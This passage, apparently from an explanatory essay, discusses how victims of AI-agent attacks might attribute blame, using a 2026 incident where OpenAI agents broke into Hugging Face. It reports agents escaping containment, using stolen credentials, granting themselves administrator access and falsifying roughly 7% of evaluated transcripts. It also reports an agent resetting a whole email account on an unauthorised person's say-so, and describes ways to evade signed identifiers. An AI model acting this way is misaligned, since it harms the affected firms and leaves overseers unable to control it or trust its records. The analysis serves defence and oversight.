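| **Hugging Face users' accounts** | Agents used credentials they had found online | Those users |
| **Public dataset pages on Hugging Face** | Agents passed commands and results through them | Hugging Face itself |
| **Public web tools** | Agents relayed data through them | The tools' operators and other users |
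| **OpenAI's internal software service** | Agents reached the internet through it | OpenAI, which didn't yet know it was involved |

OpenAI (2026) reports, in updates to its first statement about the incident, that the agents used four outside accounts. With two of these, the agents only read data, and neither account helped them break into Hugging Face. A rule that treated every account the agents had used as hostile would also have harmed the owners of those two.

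Names could also have misled the defenders. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face issued a correction on July 30 about the application on Modal. An unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a public security benchmark. Anyone who relied on the label could have blamed the benchmark's developers.

A counter-attack after July 16 could not have stopped the intrusion, which had ended on July 13, and it might have destroyed the best evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs recovered from the hijacked application. If Hugging Face had wiped that machine in retaliation, it would have known far less about who had attacked it.

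Schneier also thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The evidence available on July 16 was equally consistent with a Chinese origin.

### Can software find the culprit?

A person can't read thousands of long logs quickly, so researchers have tried to automate the search. The best-known test is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes it as a set of 184 logs from tasks that teams of agents failed. Computer-generated teams produced 126 logs, and one hand-built system produced the other 58. For each log, human experts agreed on which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find both: reading the whole log at once, judging it step by step, and repeatedly narrowing down the part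 that contained the mistake.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes these results for direct screening by a language model:

| | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| **58 logs from the hand-built system** | 53% | 19% |
| **126 logs from generated teams** | 42% | 29% |

Direct screening identified the right agent in about 46% of all 184 logs. In at least 20 of the 58 logs from the hand-built system, it identified the right agent but the wrong step. A victim that relied on this method might punish the right agent for a harmless action. The paper's own method identified the step more accurately, but every method tested was much less accurate for steps than for agents.

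Human judgments of who caused a failure can also be wrong. A successor, Who&When Pro, avoids relying on them. *ReCast* (2026) explains that its makers inserted an error into successful runs and kept only the 12,326 that then failed, so they knew who was responsible. Inserted errors can leave clues that a real failure would not, and *BLADE* (2026) removed data that revealed where the errors were before testing its methods. *DeFA* (2026) points out that even with inserted errors, some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

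Some studies also count an answer as correct if it is within a few steps of the right one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports accuracy with and without this allowance. A near miss can help a programmer find a fault, but the step it identifies may have been taken by an innocent agent.

These tests are easier than A's problem in some ways. The logs show which agent took each step, so the software has to find whose action caused the failure, but not who used a shared credential. The agents are on the same team and aren't trying to hide. In every log, an agent caused the failure, so the tests can't measure how often a method would wrongly blame an agent for a disk failure.

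### Identifiers and signed records

An agent identifier is a name that other parties can check. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, so that two copies of one model would have different ones. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses linking an agent's actions to a person or firm that can answer for them. A system with signed records could work like this:

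1. The operator proves its identity to an issuer, which registers the agent together with a public key. The agent keeps the matching private key.
2. The agent signs each request with its private key. The server checks the signature against the public key and refuses requests without a valid one.
3. The server adds the signed request to a log. Each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would leave a mismatch.
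4. If the agent delegates work, it signs a permission that states the task and its limits. The second agent attaches this permission to its own requests.

On the server, this would stop C from using the account it shares with A and B to hide its actions. If a script deleted A's files, the administrator could trace the permissions from the agent that ran it back to the one that first gave the order. Shapira and colleagues note that in February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which prioritizes standards for agent identity, authorization and security.

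A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. At OpenAI, agents obtained a signing key and used it to issue themselves administrator credentials, which the internal service accepted. A signature also can't prove that a record was accurate when the agent signed it. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but it shows why the service that receives a command, rather than the agent that sends it, should record it.

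An identifier also does not show what an agent was trying to do. Even if Ash had signed every command correctly, its signatures would not have revealed that Natalie lacked the authority to give the order. The signatures might not identify the model either, because an operator could register an agent and later connect a different model to it. A provider could sign a statement that its model produced a particular output, but a person who runs a downloaded model privately has no provider to sign one.

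An attacker can evade a registration system by stealing a registered agent's key, or by never registering if the victim can't refuse unsigned requests. A single server can easily refuse them, but a public website that has to accept visitors from everywhere can't, and an intruder who has found a security flaw may not need permission at all. Identifiers are therefore more useful for clearing honest agents than for exposing hostile ones. They may also make a stolen identity more valuable, and better attribution can sometimes weaken deterrence by making other suspects harder to convict.

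### Waiting for better evidence

One limit on retaliation is a minimum level of evidence, which protects against false alarms and misidentification. Suppose agent A has been harmed, four other agents are equally suspect, and A has a method that identifies the culprit correctly 53% of the time. If A punished whichever agent the method identified, it would punish an innocent one 47% of the time. Now suppose A has two such methods, whose mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three innocent agents. When both identify the same agent, they are right about 80% of the time, which would be enough if A required 75% certainty before retaliating.

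But the two methods would agree in only about 36% of cases, so A would leave most attacks unpunished. The methods would probably also make some of the same mistakes if they relied on the same language model. An attacker that knew A's threshold could try to leave just enough doubt to avoid punishment.

Waiting gives a victim time to gather more evidence. Suppose A is 80% sure that B is guilty, and that A gains 0.25 by retaliating if B is guilty but loses 0.75 if B is innocent. Retaliating at once is worth 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.05 on average. If an investigation would reveal the truth, A could wait and retaliate only if B is guilty, which is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 on average, minus whatever A loses by waiting. A should wait unless it would lose more than 0.15 by doing so, even though it already has enough evidence to justify retaliating.

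Delaying retaliation weakens the threat, but even a long-delayed retaliation can deter patient players. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a defector gains 2 points at once and loses 3 to a single retaliation n rounds later. The threat still deters if 3δⁿ is at least 2, where δ is the discount factor. At δ = 0.99, the retaliation can come up to 40 rounds after the defection, but at δ = 0.9 it can come at most 3 rounds after. Players also have to use the delay to check what happened. If two tit-for-tat players merely waited longer before each reply, they would keep retaliating against each other, only at longer intervals.

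Some evidence supports delaying punishment, but defence has to be immediate. A forced wait made couples less aggressive in the noise-blast experiment, and agents that revised their view of a partner less frequently were more cooperative. At Hugging Face, the culprit became known four days after the disclosure, without any retaliation. But the company could not have waited four days to defend itself. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

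### Replies that do less harm

A reply weaker than the harm helps offset any overestimate of the attack's force, and limits the damage if the victim has blamed the wrong party. But it deters attacks less, as in the earlier example with biased logs, and the evidence for replying this way is mostly theoretical.

Hugging Face responded without punishing anyone. It closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. Measures like these can discourage attacks by reducing what the attacker gains, even when the victim doesn't know who the attacker was. On the server, A could restore its files and make the directory read-only. However, the victim has to do all the work, and a read-only directory also inconveniences innocent agents.

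An agent can also misjudge how drastic its own action is. Ash chose to reset an entire account when the aim was to remove one email. Limiting an agent's permissions may therefore be more reliable than telling it to respond in proportion. For example, A can't revoke B's credentials by mistake if it doesn't have permission to revoke them.

### Explanations and outside judges

A way to apologize and explain helps when a victim has mistaken an accident for hostility, or when the two sides have different records. The evidence is mixed. Language-model agents working on a shared codebase made truces by leaving each other explanations, but the models in Payne's war games never admitted an accident.

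OpenAI could not have apologised on July 17, because it didn't know it had done anything. Neither firm knew OpenAI was involved until a routine question about leaked credentials revealed it. This suggests such a channel should let parties compare evidence even when neither knows of anything to confess. If the firms had compared server names and accounts on July 17, they might have found the connection sooner, and OpenAI could have stopped its agents before they took control of more of its own network. Comparing evidence has a drawback, since each side has to reveal something about its systems to a possible enemy.

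A neutral adjudicator can address disputes about who acted and why by examining both sides' private records and publishing a finding, but this takes time and access. METR's investigation is the closest example, although it was not a trial. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied free. They published their report on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack.

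OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. METR acknowledges that its concern not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its editing choices, though it stands by its conclusions. A court would depend less on the company's goodwill. Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under US computer fraud law. The prospect of a trial might make a company contain its agents more carefully, but might also make it slower to admit that they had escaped.

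In an essay on interacting agents, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI proposes neutral environments for testing models from different companies together. These tests could reveal pairs of agents that get stuck retaliating against each other, as a contrite player and Pavlov do, but they would not settle a dispute that had already begun.

### Human approval

SIPRI warns that an attacking agent and a defending agent could each learn that aggression works best, and that their conflict could spiral without human oversight and rules for managing escalation. Requiring a person to approve retaliation could interrupt such a spiral. An approver who knows what the accused agent was supposed to be doing could also catch an accusation that makes no sense. The requirement has to be limited to the decision to strike back, because agents can act too quickly for a person to approve each response.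 The agents that attacked Hugging Face took a recorded action about every 22 seconds for four and a half days, which would still have left time for a person to decide once whether to retaliate.

The person reviewing an agent's actions also needs the right information and authority. OpenAI's staff looked at the suspicious activity in June and let the test continue. Ash asked for confirmation before it reset its email account, but it asked the wrong person, Natalie, whose approval made a harmful action look supervised.

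People are also not always available. The attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. If nobody answers, an agent should presumably be allowed to defend itself but not to retaliate.

### The US–China incident channel

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The channel is meant to help calm serious incidents. But the announcement gave no starting date, and according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026),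 it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China alert channel as a way for either country to warn the other promptly, as quoted by Russian state media in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The governments were still developing it as of November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), so there is no record yet of how well it works.

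OpenAI took a week after the intrusion ended to discover that its agents were probably responsible. During that week, a channel between governments would have helped only if they had used it to compare evidence, because a government can pass on only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that the US and China would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He expects that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be one likely trigger.

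Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A channel for governments to warn each other could help most with accidents, but a government could also use it to pass off a deliberate attack as one. A warning is somewhat more believable if a government reports an escaped agent before the victim has noticed anything, because the government gives up its chance of going undetected. It gives up very little if it explains itself only after being accused.
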